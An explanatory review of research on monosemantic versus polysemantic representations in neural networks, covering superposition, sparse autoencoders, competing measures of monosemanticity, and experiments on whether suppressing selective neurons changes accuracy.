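# Do monosemantic representations make neural networks more robust and better at generalizing?

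## What is a monosemantic representation, and what is it said to improve?

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into lists of numbers and computes its answer from them. Each list is a representation of the input, and each position in the list is a unit. A representation is monosemantic when each of its units responds to one concept, meaning a property of the input that a person could name, such as "French text" or "boathouse". It is polysemantic when single units respond to several unrelated concepts. The distinction comes from interpretability research, which tries to explain what trained networks compute. Researchers can treat a monosemantic unit as a label for its concept, without having to guess which of several meanings applies. Since 2023, researchers have also asked whether monosemantic units change how well a network performs.

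Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched seven language models of the open Pythia family for neurons (the network's own units) that respond to particular concepts. Some were active on French text and almost inactive on other text. When they held one such neuron at zero in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, the model's prediction error on French sequences rose by 8% on average, while its error on other languages barely rose. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that instead responds to several unrelated kinds of text: academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

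In practice, monosemanticity is a matter of degree. Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, define the term strictly. They divide all inputs into non-overlapping groups, one per concept, and call a neuron monosemantic if it is active on every input in one group and on no other input. The French neuron fails this test because it also fires on French names in text that is not French. Gurnee and colleagues regard such exceptions as compatible with the neuron's main role, but they stress that it is hard to prove any neuron monosemantic, since it may also respond to a concept so rare that no random sample contains it. Several neurons in their study looked like almost perfect detectors of a single compound word, such as "prime factors", until a wider search of text showed them firing on a great many unrelated word sequences.

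### Superposition and interference

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained on artificial data built from known concepts. The representation is the sum of the directions of all concepts present, and the network reads a concept back by taking the dot product of that sum with the concept's direction.

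Take three concepts and two dimensions. Two concepts could each have an axis to themselves, but then nothing is left for the third. The alternative is to space the three directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The cosine between any two of the three concept directions is −0.5. If only concept 1 is present, at strength 1, the representation is (1, 0). The readout of concept 1 is correctly 1, but the readouts of concepts 2 and 3 are −0.5 each, although neither is present. This unwanted effect of one concept on the readout of another is called interference. The ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative values with zero. Here it removes the error completely, giving readouts of 1, 0 and 0.

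The concepts interfere when they occur together. When concepts 1 and 2 are both present, each lowers the other's readout from 1 to 0.5. When all three are present, their directions cancel and every readout is zero, so the network cannot distinguish this case from one in which no concept is present. The arrangement also makes the units polysemantic. The first coordinate is 1 for concept 1 and −0.5 for each of the others, and no rotation of the triangle produces a coordinate that responds to only one concept.

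Whether the triangle reduces error depends on how often the concepts occur. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others, and error is the sum of the squared errors of the three readouts. Giving two concepts an axis each and always guessing p for the third produces an average error of p(1 − p). The triangle errs only when concepts coincide, so its average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The two are equal at p = 1/3. At p = 0.05 the triangle's error is about twelve times smaller, and at p = 0.5 it is more than twice as large. Elhage and colleagues observed the same pattern in networks that learned their own directions. With five concepts and two dimensions, a network trained on concepts that are usually present represented only the two most important. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

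### Two ways to obtain monosemantic units

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained on the activations of a network that has already finished training. It learns to rebuild those activations using only a few of its own units, called latents, at a time. The encoder computes the latents by multiplying the activations by learned weights, adding a bias and setting negative values to zero. The decoder gives each latent a direction in the space of the original neurons and adds these directions up, each weighted by how active its latent is. Training minimizes the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total activity of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero for any given input. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded activation vectors, and focused their analysis on a version with 4,096 latents. With eight latents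 per neuron, concepts that had to share neurons can each have their own latent. *Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant that replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps the K largest latents and sets the others to zero. Neither version changes the original network, but using the latents in place of the activations loses whatever the SAE failed to rebuild.

The other way is to constrain the network while it trains. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from contrastive pretraining, in which a network learns from unlabelled images. The network receives two altered copies of the same image, and the training objective rewards a large dot product between their representations and small dot products with the representations of other images. Non-negative contrastive learning (NCL) also requires every output to be zero or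 positive. Ordinary contrastive training depends only on dot products, so rotating all representations together leaves the objective unchanged, and single coordinates have no particular meaning. The NCL requirement rules out most rotations. It also means that the network can reduce the dot product of two unlike images to zero only if no unit is active for both. In the representations that Wang and colleagues show, fewer than 10% of the dimensions are active for any one image.

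### Why one would expect a loss of accuracy

The first reason is simple counting. A network with m dimensions that allows one concept per dimension can hold m concepts and must drop the others, and any answer that depends on a dropped concept becomes a guess. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy networks by penalizing activity in the hidden layer, at the price of a higher error. They expected a large price in real language models, which store a great many rare concepts. (Their own example is that language models know of people as little known to the public as some of the researchers themselves.)

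Zhang and colleagues measured this loss in a small artificial example. Each input has 40 concepts, the network has 20 dimensions, and the task is to name the concept with the highest value. A monosemantic network represents only 20 concepts, so the right answer is among them half the time, and its accuracy is 0.50. The polysemantic network reaches 0.58 on clean data, but the monosemantic network is more accurate when the researchers add noise.

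Bricken and colleagues found another reason that neurons become polysemantic, which applies even where superposition is impossible. They trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. A simple example is a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally frequent concepts, A to D, which never occur together and each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and must choose among three words in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always chooses between two words, for a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.69. This result depends on the cross-entropy loss, the standard objective for language models, which scores the probability given to the correct word. Bricken and colleagues note that it need not hold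 for squared error, which they use to train the SAE.

Both arguments concern a network with a fixed number of units. An SAE has more latents than the layer it describes has neurons, so the counting argument does not apply to it directly. Its losses come from reconstructing the layer's activations imperfectly. Elhage and colleagues add that computation is the real constraint on a network's size, and that designs which run only the neurons an input needs might have room for a separate neuron for each concept. A task may also need few of the concepts that a network could store. Telling 100 kinds of object apart requires fewer concepts than predicting the next word of any text on the internet, so the loss from using a monosemantic representation may differ between the two tasks.

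### Five claims about performance

Researchers use "performance" and "robustness" to mean at least five different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers when the training labels are right and the test inputs are unaltered. The arguments above imply that monosemantic features would reduce it. Zhang and colleagues, the strongest advocates of monosemantic features, describe them as comparable to polysemantic features on clean data and do not claim an improvement.

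Robustness to wrong labels concerns errors in the training set. Zhang and colleagues give up to 90% of the training images a wrong label chosen at random, train a linear probe (a linear classifier on top of frozen features), and then score it against correct labels. The features come from pretraining without labels, so the wrong labels can affect only the classifier. The experiment therefore tests how easily wrong labels harm a classifier trained on a given set of features.

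With changed inputs, the labels are correct but the test images differ from the training images. They have random noise added, or they are sketches where the training images were photographs. Attacked inputs are a harsher test, because an adversary picks the small change that does the most damage. Superposition may make a network more vulnerable to such attacks. In the triangle above, adding a little of concept 2 to an input that contains concept 1 lowers the readout of concept 1, which would not happen if the directions were perpendicular. But Elhage and colleagues point out that, by the same reasoning, a network made robust by removing superposition stores fewer concepts and should be less accurate on ordinary inputs.

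To learn from fewer examples, a network must avoid overfitting, which means fitting accidental patterns in a small training set and then failing on new data. Zhang and colleagues test this ability by fine-tuning a pretrained network (training it further) on as little as 10% of the labelled images.

Finally, monosemantic representations are said to make fine-tuning language models safer. A chat model trained to avoid harmful answers can become more likely to give them when a user trains it further, even on harmless material. The hope is that an update that affects fewer units at once will disturb less of what the model learned before. Zhang and colleagues examine this in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, using a modified fine-tuning method. They use the share of activations equal to zero as a proxy for monosemanticity, which is a much looser criterion than whether each unit has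 one meaning.

### The dispute since 2023

The debate over whether monosemantic neurons are desirable began with language models. In *Learning from Emergence*, which first appeared in December 2023, Wang and colleagues proposed that a decline in monosemantic neurons is a key factor in the better performance of larger networks, and that training should therefore inhibit such neurons. They were motivated partly by the French neuron, which does much less harm when switched off in a large model than in a small one. Gurnee and colleagues measured an 8% rise in error at 70 million parameters and a 0.2% rise at 6.9 billion. This is weak support, because the larger model has about 524,000 neurons and the smaller about 12,000, so one would expect any single neuron to matter less in the larger model, whatever the others are doing. Gurnee and colleagues also report that representations become sparser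 on average as models grow, and that some concepts gain a dedicated neuron only in larger models.

In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (June 2024), Yan, Xiang and colleagues argue that monosemanticity should be encouraged rather than inhibited. They object to comparing models of different sizes, because these also differ in training data and method. They also dispute that monosemanticity consistently falls as models grow. By one indirect score, the Pythia model with 410 million parameters is more monosemantic than the one with 6.9 billion, but the 1-billion model is less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. They prefer to compare a single model before and after training on human preferences, and they base their conclusion on such comparisons.

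Zhang and colleagues shifted the question from accuracy to robustness, and mostly to image classifiers, in a paper that appeared in October 2024 and then at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. They report gains in robustness. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a November 2025 survey of interpretability research by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, contrasts the view in *Learning from Emergence* that monosemanticity should be inhibited with the position of Yan and colleagues, and calls the question unsettled.

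Some of the disagreement may be only apparent, because the three groups measure different things. *Learning from Emergence* scores how far a neuron's value is from its average, Yan and colleagues score how dissimilar the activations for different inputs are, and Zhang and colleagues mostly score the extent to which the images that activate a unit belong to one class. A network's score could rise on one of these measures and fall on another.

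## How is monosemanticity measured?

Researchers have no agreed measure of monosemanticity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) makes this point about SAEs, and it also holds for ordinary neurons. Applying the strict, all-or-nothing definition requires a complete list of concepts and a rule for when a unit counts as active, and researchers have neither. Wang and colleagues explain in *Learning from Emergence* that the rule needs a threshold because a neuron's output fluctuates even on inputs unrelated to its concept, and that no known threshold suits every neuron.

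Studies therefore rely on substitute measures. A good measure would score a unit high if it responds to one concept, even a common one, and low if it responds to several unrelated concepts, even rare ones. No measure in use does both reliably.

### Measures that use class labels

A unit's semantic consistency is the share of the images activating it that belong to the most common class among them. For example, if 200 images activate a unit and the most common class is boathouses, with 30 images, the unit's semantic consistency is 15%.

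Zhang and colleagues report this measure for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, two image collections with 100 classes each, so a unit that fires equally often on every class scores 1%. Ordinary contrastive features score 1.0% on both. SAE latents score 3.1% on CIFAR-100 and 7.2% on ImageNet-100, and NCL features score 8.2% and 12.3%. The gap is larger in fine-tuned networks. With a fifth of the training images, standard fine-tuning gives 2.1% and a non-negative version gives 18.4%.

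The increases are large, but the "monosemantic" features are still far from responding to only one class each. NCL's average is 12.3%, so about seven in eight of the images that activate a typical unit come from outside its most frequent class. The average also doesn't show how much the units differ. It would be about the same if 11% of them detected a single class perfectly and the others were at chance.

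The baseline of 1.0% may reflect how activations are counted more than the features themselves. Zhang and colleagues' definition does not specify how large an activation must be to count. An ordinary contrastive feature is almost never exactly zero, so if every nonzero value counts, it is active on almost every image and scores about 1%, even if its value is much higher for boathouses than for anything else. A stricter threshold could raise the baseline without changing the network.

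Semantic consistency also depends on how often a unit fires. A unit that fires on ten images scores at least 10%, because the most frequent class contributes at least one of the ten. If the ten images are drawn at random from 100 equally common classes, the expected score is about 14%, which is higher than the NCL average.

A unit that fires often, by contrast, can score low even if it detects a class well. Zhang and colleagues' SAE keeps 256 of its 2,048 latents active for each image, so the average latent is active on 12.5% of images. Each class makes up 1% of the images, so a latent that fires this often cannot score above 8%. With 32 active latents, the limit would be 64%. Part of any difference in score between two representations may therefore come from their sparsity rather than from what their units respond to.

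Another difficulty is that classes don't correspond one-to-one with concepts. A unit that responds only to fur scores 5% if it responds equally in twenty animal classes, while a unit that responds to both wooden roofs and reflections in water scores 100% if both occur only in the boathouse photographs.

Class selectivity compares the strength of a unit's responses instead of counting images. Let μ₁ be the unit's average activation on its preferred class and μ₂ its average activation on all other classes together. The usual index is

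(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

The class selectivity index is (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is a unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ₂ is its average activation across all other classes. For activations that are never negative, the index runs from 0, when the unit responds equally to all classes, to 1, when it responds to only one. It requires no threshold, but averaging the other classes together can hide a second meaning. For example, if a unit has an average activation of 1 on boathouses, 1 on jeans and 0 on the other 98 classes, μ₂ is 1/99 and the index is 0.98, even though the unit has two unrelated meanings. Semantic consistency would give this unit 50%.

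### The Monosemantic Scale

The measure in *Learning from Emergence* uses no labels. Wang and colleagues wanted a score that a computer could update cheaply during training, without a list of concepts. They assumed that a monosemantic neuron moves far from its average value when its concept appears, and that this happens rarely. For a new value z, the Monosemantic Scale is

φ(z) = (z − z̄)² / S²

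where z̄ and S² are the mean and variance of the neuron's values on earlier inputs.

Suppose a neuron's activation was 0 on 99 inputs and 10 on one. Its mean is 0.1 and its variance is 1.0. If the next value is 10, the score is 9.9² / 1.0, or about 98. If the next value is 0, the score is 0.01.

The score does not depend on what the inputs have in common. It is 98 whether the two inputs that produced a 10 are both in French or one is in French and the other is an HTTP request. For a neuron with only two values, the score on an active input is approximately (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of inputs that activate it. The strength of the activation cancels out, so the score depends only on how rarely the neuron activates. A neuron that perfectly detects a concept present in half of all inputs therefore scores 1, while one that responds to five unrelated concepts, each present in 0.2% of inputs,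 scores 99.

Averaging the score over all of a neuron's inputs does not distinguish one neuron from another, because the average is about 1 for every neuron. The score divides each squared distance from the mean by the variance, which is itself the average squared distance. In the example, 99 scores of 0.01 and one of 98 average 0.99. Only the scores on particular inputs, or on groups of inputs, can be informative.

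The score has one advantage over measures that look for large positive values. It squares the deviation, so it also detects neurons whose values drop in response to a concept. *Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron whose value is usually well above zero but falls on English text.

The same paper contains the first substantial check of the score. The researchers used sparse probing, which tests how well a neuron's output predicts a labelled concept. Gurnee and colleagues had used this method to find the French neuron. In Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the researchers selected the ten neurons that best predicted concepts and computed each neuron's average score on inputs with and without its concept. The average was clearly higher when the concept was present.

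The selection nearly guarantees this result. Probing picks neurons whose values differ between inputs with and without the concept, and any neuron that separates a minority of inputs from the rest will pass. If one input in nine has the concept, the neuron's overall mean is eight times closer to its average without the concept than to its average with it. Squaring these distances gives a ratio of 64 to 1, before accounting for variation within each group.

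A harder comparison used ten neurons picked at random. For each, the researchers took its highest average score on any concept and compared it with the scores of the probed neurons. The probed neurons scored higher, except on programming languages in the 70-million-parameter model, where the random neurons did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the probing, which found no good detectors of programming languages in that model. The comparison still omits the most important case, a neuron that fires rarely and on unrelated inputs. It also averages scores over inputs with the same label, whereas the training method has to act on single inputs without labels.

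The researchers also measured how often the score picks out the wrong inputs, by flagging the highest scores and counting how many came from inputs outside the neuron's own best-scoring concept. In the 70-million-parameter model, with 1% of neurons flagged, the error was 5.2% when the concepts were natural languages, 21.8% when they were sources of text and 67% when they were programming languages. Flagging at random among nine equally common concepts would be wrong 89% of the time. The researchers suspect the labelled data is more at fault than the score. Of the 37 neurons that detected a programming language well, 21 responded to Python and none to HTML or XML. But if the labels are at fault, results from two of the three datasets aren't evidence for or against the score.

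### Weights, biases and zeros

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a score that requires no inputs at all. It multiplies the length of a neuron's vector of incoming weights by its bias, the constant that the neuron adds before its activation function. The reasoning comes from a small model like the triangle of concepts in two dimensions. Place n concept directions of length 1 evenly around a circle, and let only one concept occur at a time. A neuron should output 1 for its own concept and 0 for the two neighbouring ones. If its weights point along its own concept's direction with length w, and its bias is b, then

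w + b = 1 and w cos(2π/n) + b = 0

With four concepts, the solution is w = 1 and b = 0, so the product is 0. With eight, neighbouring concepts are closer together, so the neuron needs larger weights and a negative bias to cancel their interference. The solution is then w = 3.41 and b = −2.41, and the product is −8.2. A lower product thus indicates more concepts in the same space. Yan and colleagues give a different expression for the product, cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1), which also falls as the number of concepts, n, rises.

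In this derivation, however, every neuron responds to exactly one concept, while the number of concepts that share its input varies. The product therefore measures how crowded the input is, and a neuron can be monosemantic even when its input is crowded. A negative bias also makes a neuron fire less often, which lowers its score on this measure but tends to raise its Monosemantic Scale on the inputs that do activate it, so the two measures can rank the same neurons in opposite orders.

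The two scores have led to different conclusions about model size. Yan and colleagues doubt that monosemanticity declines with size because of their results with the product. By that score, GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters appear more monosemantic than the one with 355 million, while the related GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion, appears less monosemantic than all three. *Learning Towards Emergence* reports a decline across six Pythia models, based on the Monosemantic Scale of 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in each. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of models, since the product also gives irregular results for Pythia. Neither score directly tests whether a neuron has one meaning.

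Zhang and colleagues use an even simpler proxy for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share of activations that are zero. This share is 0% with LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, and between 37% and 46% with MonoLoRA, a sparse variant. Most smooth functions almost never output exactly zero, so a jump from 0% can reflect a change in the function that produces the activations more than a change in what they mean. The measure also cannot distinguish a neuron active on all French texts from one active on an equally large random selection. In Bricken and colleagues' models, neurons remained polysemantic even though only one was active at a time.

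### Feature decorrelation

Yan and colleagues could not use the product of weights and bias for Llama models, which have no bias terms, so they measured decorrelation instead. They ran 1,000 texts through Llama 2 and computed 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations for different texts. A score near 1 means that the activations for two texts point in nearly perpendicular directions.

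"Decorrelation" can mean that two neurons don't rise and fall together across many inputs, or that two inputs don't produce similar activations across many neurons. Yan and colleagues' measure compares inputs. Neither kind of decorrelation establishes that a neuron has one meaning.

For neurons, take two independent concepts a and b that vary equally, and let the neurons compute

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

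The covariance of u and v is half the variance of a minus half the variance of b, which is zero, so the neurons are uncorrelated even though each responds to both concepts. Similarly, in the triangle with three concepts in two dimensions, the two coordinates are uncorrelated if the concepts are independent and equally variable, although the representation is in superposition and both coordinates are polysemantic.

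A measure based on the cosine similarity between inputs cannot detect whether concepts line up with single neurons, because rotating the representation doesn't change that similarity. Suppose one text contains only concept a and another only concept b, and two neurons have activations (1, 0) for the first text and (0, 1) for the second. Each neuron is monosemantic, and the cosine similarity is 0. Rotating the representation by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both concepts, but the similarity is still 0. Random noise would also score well, since random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

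Yan and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for the link. They start from Elhage and colleagues' toy-model measure of superposition, which adds up the squared dot products between the directions of different concepts. This measure is 0.5 for each concept in the triangle, so it detects the superposition that the correlation between neurons misses. If the directions are all perpendicular, WᵀW is a diagonal matrix, D. Yan and colleagues then write the activations as Z = WX, where X holds the inputs, assume XᵀX = I, and conclude that ZᵀZ = D.

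The last step does not follow. Substituting gives

ZᵀZ = XᵀWᵀWX = XᵀDX

and this is not diagonal in general. Let the inputs be (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are perpendicular and have length 1. Let the network leave the first coordinate unchanged and double the second, so that D has the entries 1 and 4. Each neuron depends on one coordinate only. The activations are (0.71, 1.41) and (0.71, −1.41), and their dot product is −1.5, where the argument requires 0.

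The conclusion holds when all of D's entries are equal, because XᵀDX is then a multiple of the identity. Even so, the argument shows only that perpendicular concept directions keep perpendicular inputs perpendicular. Using decorrelation as a proxy for monosemanticity requires the reverse, that decorrelated activations imply neurons with one meaning, and the 45-degree rotation is a counterexample to that.

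Yan and colleagues also add a decorrelation penalty, ‖zzᵀ − I‖², to the training objective, but they don't make clear what it compares. They first define z as the activation vector for a single input. With z scaled to length 1, the penalty would then be the same for every input and could not affect training, so z must hold several vectors. The penalty compares the rows of z. These could be inputs, which fits the measure they report, or neurons, which fits their statement that the penalty is common in self-supervised learning, where it keeps dimensions from becoming redundant. The examples above apply to both readings.

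Yan and colleagues' remaining evidence is that the measures change in similar ways. After training on human preferences, the product of weights and bias rises in the early layers of GPT-2 models, and decorrelation rises in Llama 2. But these are different models, and two scores can respond similarly to one kind of training without measuring the same property. Yan and colleagues also treat greater variance across a layer's neurons as a sign of sparsity, but doubling every activation quadruples the variance without changing which neurons are active.

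### Newer scores for sparse autoencoders

Research on SAEs has produced more detailed measures of what activates a unit. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, start by listing the 80 neurons with the highest average activation for each concept and computing the share common to all concepts. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, the share falls from about 38% in the language model Gemma-2-2B to about 18% in an SAE with some 16,000 latents. A neuron on every list but one does not count as shared.

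Their main measure, the concept separability score, uses a neuron's full range of values. For each of k concepts, they estimate how the neuron's activations are distributed. They then take the entropy (a measure of spread) of the combined distribution and subtract the average entropy of the separate ones. This difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD. The score of a neuron is

√(JSD / log₂ k)

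The score is 0 if a neuron behaves identically for all concepts and 1 if its activation distributions for different concepts never overlap. Across five datasets, Fereidouni and colleagues report average scores of 0.31 to 0.41 for Gemma's own neurons, 0.43 to 0.65 for a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 latents, and 0.45 to 0.71 for one with 65,000.

A neuron can score high even if it responds to several concepts, as long as one can tell the concept from the neuron's value. For example, a neuron that outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four concepts responds to all of them and scores 1. A neuron that outputs 1 for the first concept and 0 for the others scores 0.64 by the formula, if the zeros count among its values. With 14 concepts, as in one of the datasets, this second kind of neuron scores 0.31, below the average of 0.41 for Gemma's neurons on that dataset. Fereidouni and colleagues partly accept this,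 arguing that a neuron may still count as monosemantic if its responses to several concepts are clearly separate.

They also assign a score of 1 to any neuron that activates on only one concept. This corrects the score of a perfect detector, but it gives the same score to a latent that fires on just one text in the dataset. Large SAEs probably have more such latents, so the rule may explain some of their advantage.

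For images, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces the MonoSemanticity score, which doesn't require labels. A separate, pretrained network turns each image into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of images that activate a unit, with more weight on strong activations. The score is unrelated to the Monosemantic Scale, which is also abbreviated MS. It is a more direct measure of monosemanticity than rarity is, because it measures how much the images resemble one another.

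The score depends heavily on which separate network is used to measure the similarity between images. Filus and Pokuciński found that the average similarity between images in general was 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.07 with DINOv3. A unit that fires on random images would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3. The scores of real SAE latents followed the same order, so scores from studies that use different networks can't be meaningfully compared.

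Their alternative compares images by the SAE latents they activate. If one image activates latents for wings, beaks and feathers, and another activates latents for wings, beaks and water, they share two of four latents, so their similarity is 0.5. A latent's score is the average of this similarity over pairs of images that activate it. This score's correlation with the MonoSemanticity score exceeded 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs trained on DINOv3 features. The method needs neither labels nor a second network, but each latent's score depends on the other latents of the same SAE, which may themselves be polysemantic. A latent for a concept that occurs in many settings, such as the colour red, would also score low.

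### Which study uses which measure

| Study | Measure | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, image models | Semantic consistency | Class labels | Depends on the activation threshold and on how often a unit fires |
| Zhang and colleagues, language model | Share of zero activations | Activations | Ignores what the active inputs have in common |
| Wang and colleagues, *Learning from Emergence* | Monosemantic Scale | Activations | Measures rarity, not meaning |
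| Wang and colleagues, *Learning Towards Emergence* | Monosemantic Scale, checked by sparse probing | Activations and labelled concepts | No test on neurons that fire rarely on unrelated inputs |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Sparse probing; product of weight norm and bias | Labelled concepts; weights | Probing misses unlisted concepts; the product measures crowding in the input |
| Yan and colleagues | Product of weight norm and bias (GPT-2); decorrelation (Llama) | Weights; activations | Decorrelated neurons can be polysemantic |
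| Fereidouni and colleagues | Overlap of top neurons; concept separability | Labelled concepts | A neuron with a different level for each concept gets the top score |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* | MonoSemanticity score | A second network | Depends on which network one uses |
| Filus and Pokuciński | Overlap of active latents | The SAE's own latents | Judges latents by other latents |

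## Does suppressing single-concept neurons raise accuracy?

Two of the measures above, class selectivity and the Monosemantic Scale, can be computed during training, so researchers have trained networks to lower them and measured the effect on accuracy. Lowering class selectivity raised accuracy by two percentage points in one image network but did not raise it in two others. Lowering the Monosemantic Scale has mostly been accompanied by gains of about a point or less, and researchers repeated few of those experiments.

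### Class selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, switched off single units in trained image classifiers by fixing their output at zero, and measured how much the error on test images rose. In a small network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), it was −0.428, so switching off more selective units tended to raise the error less. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers.

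Morcos and colleagues also switched off growing numbers of units in random order. Among 192 CIFAR-10 networks trained with various settings, those that tolerated these losses better tended to have higher test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.914. Batch normalization, a common training step that rescales activations, made networks more tolerant. It also made their units less selective, although each unit carried more total information about class. The researchers concluded that selective units may be harmful and left the question to further work.

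That caution was justified. A network with several copies of each single-concept detector can tolerate the loss of units, so tolerating the loss is not evidence of polysemanticity. Batch normalization also changes training in several ways, any of which could explain the better accuracy.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, add that switching off units in a finished network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore controlled selectivity during training, with an extra term in the training objective:

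loss = cross-entropy − α × (mean class selectivity)

Selectivity is averaged within each layer and then across layers, so that layers with many units don't dominate. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Three convolutional networks (a standard design for images) were trained with 20 random seeds for every setting. Tiny ImageNet, the harder of the two datasets, has 200 classes.

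| Network and dataset | Mean class selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | From 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | About 2% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 5 | 0.5% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 10 | About 1% lower |

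The accuracy gain for ResNet18 is well established. The margins of error are below 0.2 points, and every strength tested between α = −0.1 and α = −2.5 gave a significant improvement. But ResNet18 was the only one of the three networks that improved. The results for the other two show only that a network can do without most of its class selectivity with little loss of accuracy, not that selectivity does harm. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. For ResNet18, the drop was significant at the smallest strength tested, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%.

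A network might lower the penalty by rotating its representation so that no single unit is selective but some combination of units is. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the combination of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The penalty therefore seems to have removed selectivity from most of the network rather than shifted it to combinations of units.

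These results are weaker evidence about monosemanticity than they seem, because classes are not the same as concepts. Monosemantic neurons can have very different selectivity indices. The fur detector described earlier, which responds equally to 20 of 100 classes, has an average activation of 1 on its preferred class and 19/99, or 0.19, on the others, so its index is 0.68. A boathouse detector scores 1, and a detector of horizontal edges, which occur in every class, scores close to 0. A network could therefore reduce the penalty by replacing detectors of whole classes with detectors of parts that many classes share, which might well help it classify new images.

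Rewarding selectivity also did not produce clean single-class detectors. At α = 0.7, where accuracy had already dropped, most units were still active on at least 80% of the inputs. Leavitt and Morcos report this to rule out that units had stopped responding to most images. The experiment therefore did not test the sparse units that advocates of monosemanticity have in mind.

### Reversing the gradient

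In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang and colleagues choose which neurons to suppress by their Monosemantic Scale, which is high when a neuron is unusually far from its average value. Their method, MEmeL, is a module that they insert after a layer during training and remove for testing. For each input, it does the following:

1. It scores every neuron in the layer, using a running mean and variance of the neuron's earlier values.
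2. It takes the neuron with the highest score and passes that neuron's mean to the next layer in place of its actual value.
3. It reverses the gradient that flows back to the neuron, which is the signal that tells training whether to raise or lower the neuron's value.

The second step forces the later layers to manage without the neuron. The third is necessary because replacing the value can otherwise make the neuron respond more strongly than before. Suppose a neuron has a mean of 1 and outputs z = 7 on a picture of a cat, and the later layers work best when they receive a 7. Let z′ be the value they actually receive, and let the loss be ½(z′ − 7)². The module passes on z′ = 1. The slope of the loss there is −6, so training tries to raise z′, and with a step size of 0.1 it tries to raise it by 0.6. What happens to the neuron depends on how the module computes z′:

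- If z′ is simply the constant 1, no gradient reaches the neuron, and this input teaches it nothing.
- If z′ = z − 6, with the 6 held constant, raising z′ means raising z. The neuron's value goes from 7 to 7.6, further from its mean.
- If z′ = −z + 8, with the 8 held constant, raising z′ means lowering z. The neuron's value goes from 7 to 6.4, closer to its mean.

MEmeL uses the last formula. (In a real network the update changes the weights that produce z, but the direction is the same if the step is small.) The method relies on the neuron's original value being useful. If the later layers worked best when the neuron's value was 0, the loss would be ½z′², an ordinary training step would lower z′ by 0.1, and the reversed gradient would raise the neuron to 7.1. Wang and colleagues accordingly prove that the method works only on the assumption that the loss grows as z′ moves away from z.

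They tested MEmeL by fine-tuning a pretrained BERT, a language model from 2018, on GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks. They also fine-tuned three sizes of pretrained Swin-Transformer, an image classifier, on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The tuned version of MEmeL uses the best of 25 combinations of how many neurons to suppress and how strongly.

| | Unmodified | Constant mean | Mean, gradient not reversed | MEmeL | MEmeL, tuned |
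|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, GLUE average | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet accuracy | 80.9 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| Swin-S, ImageNet accuracy | 83.2 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 83.5 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet accuracy | 85.1 | 84.6 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

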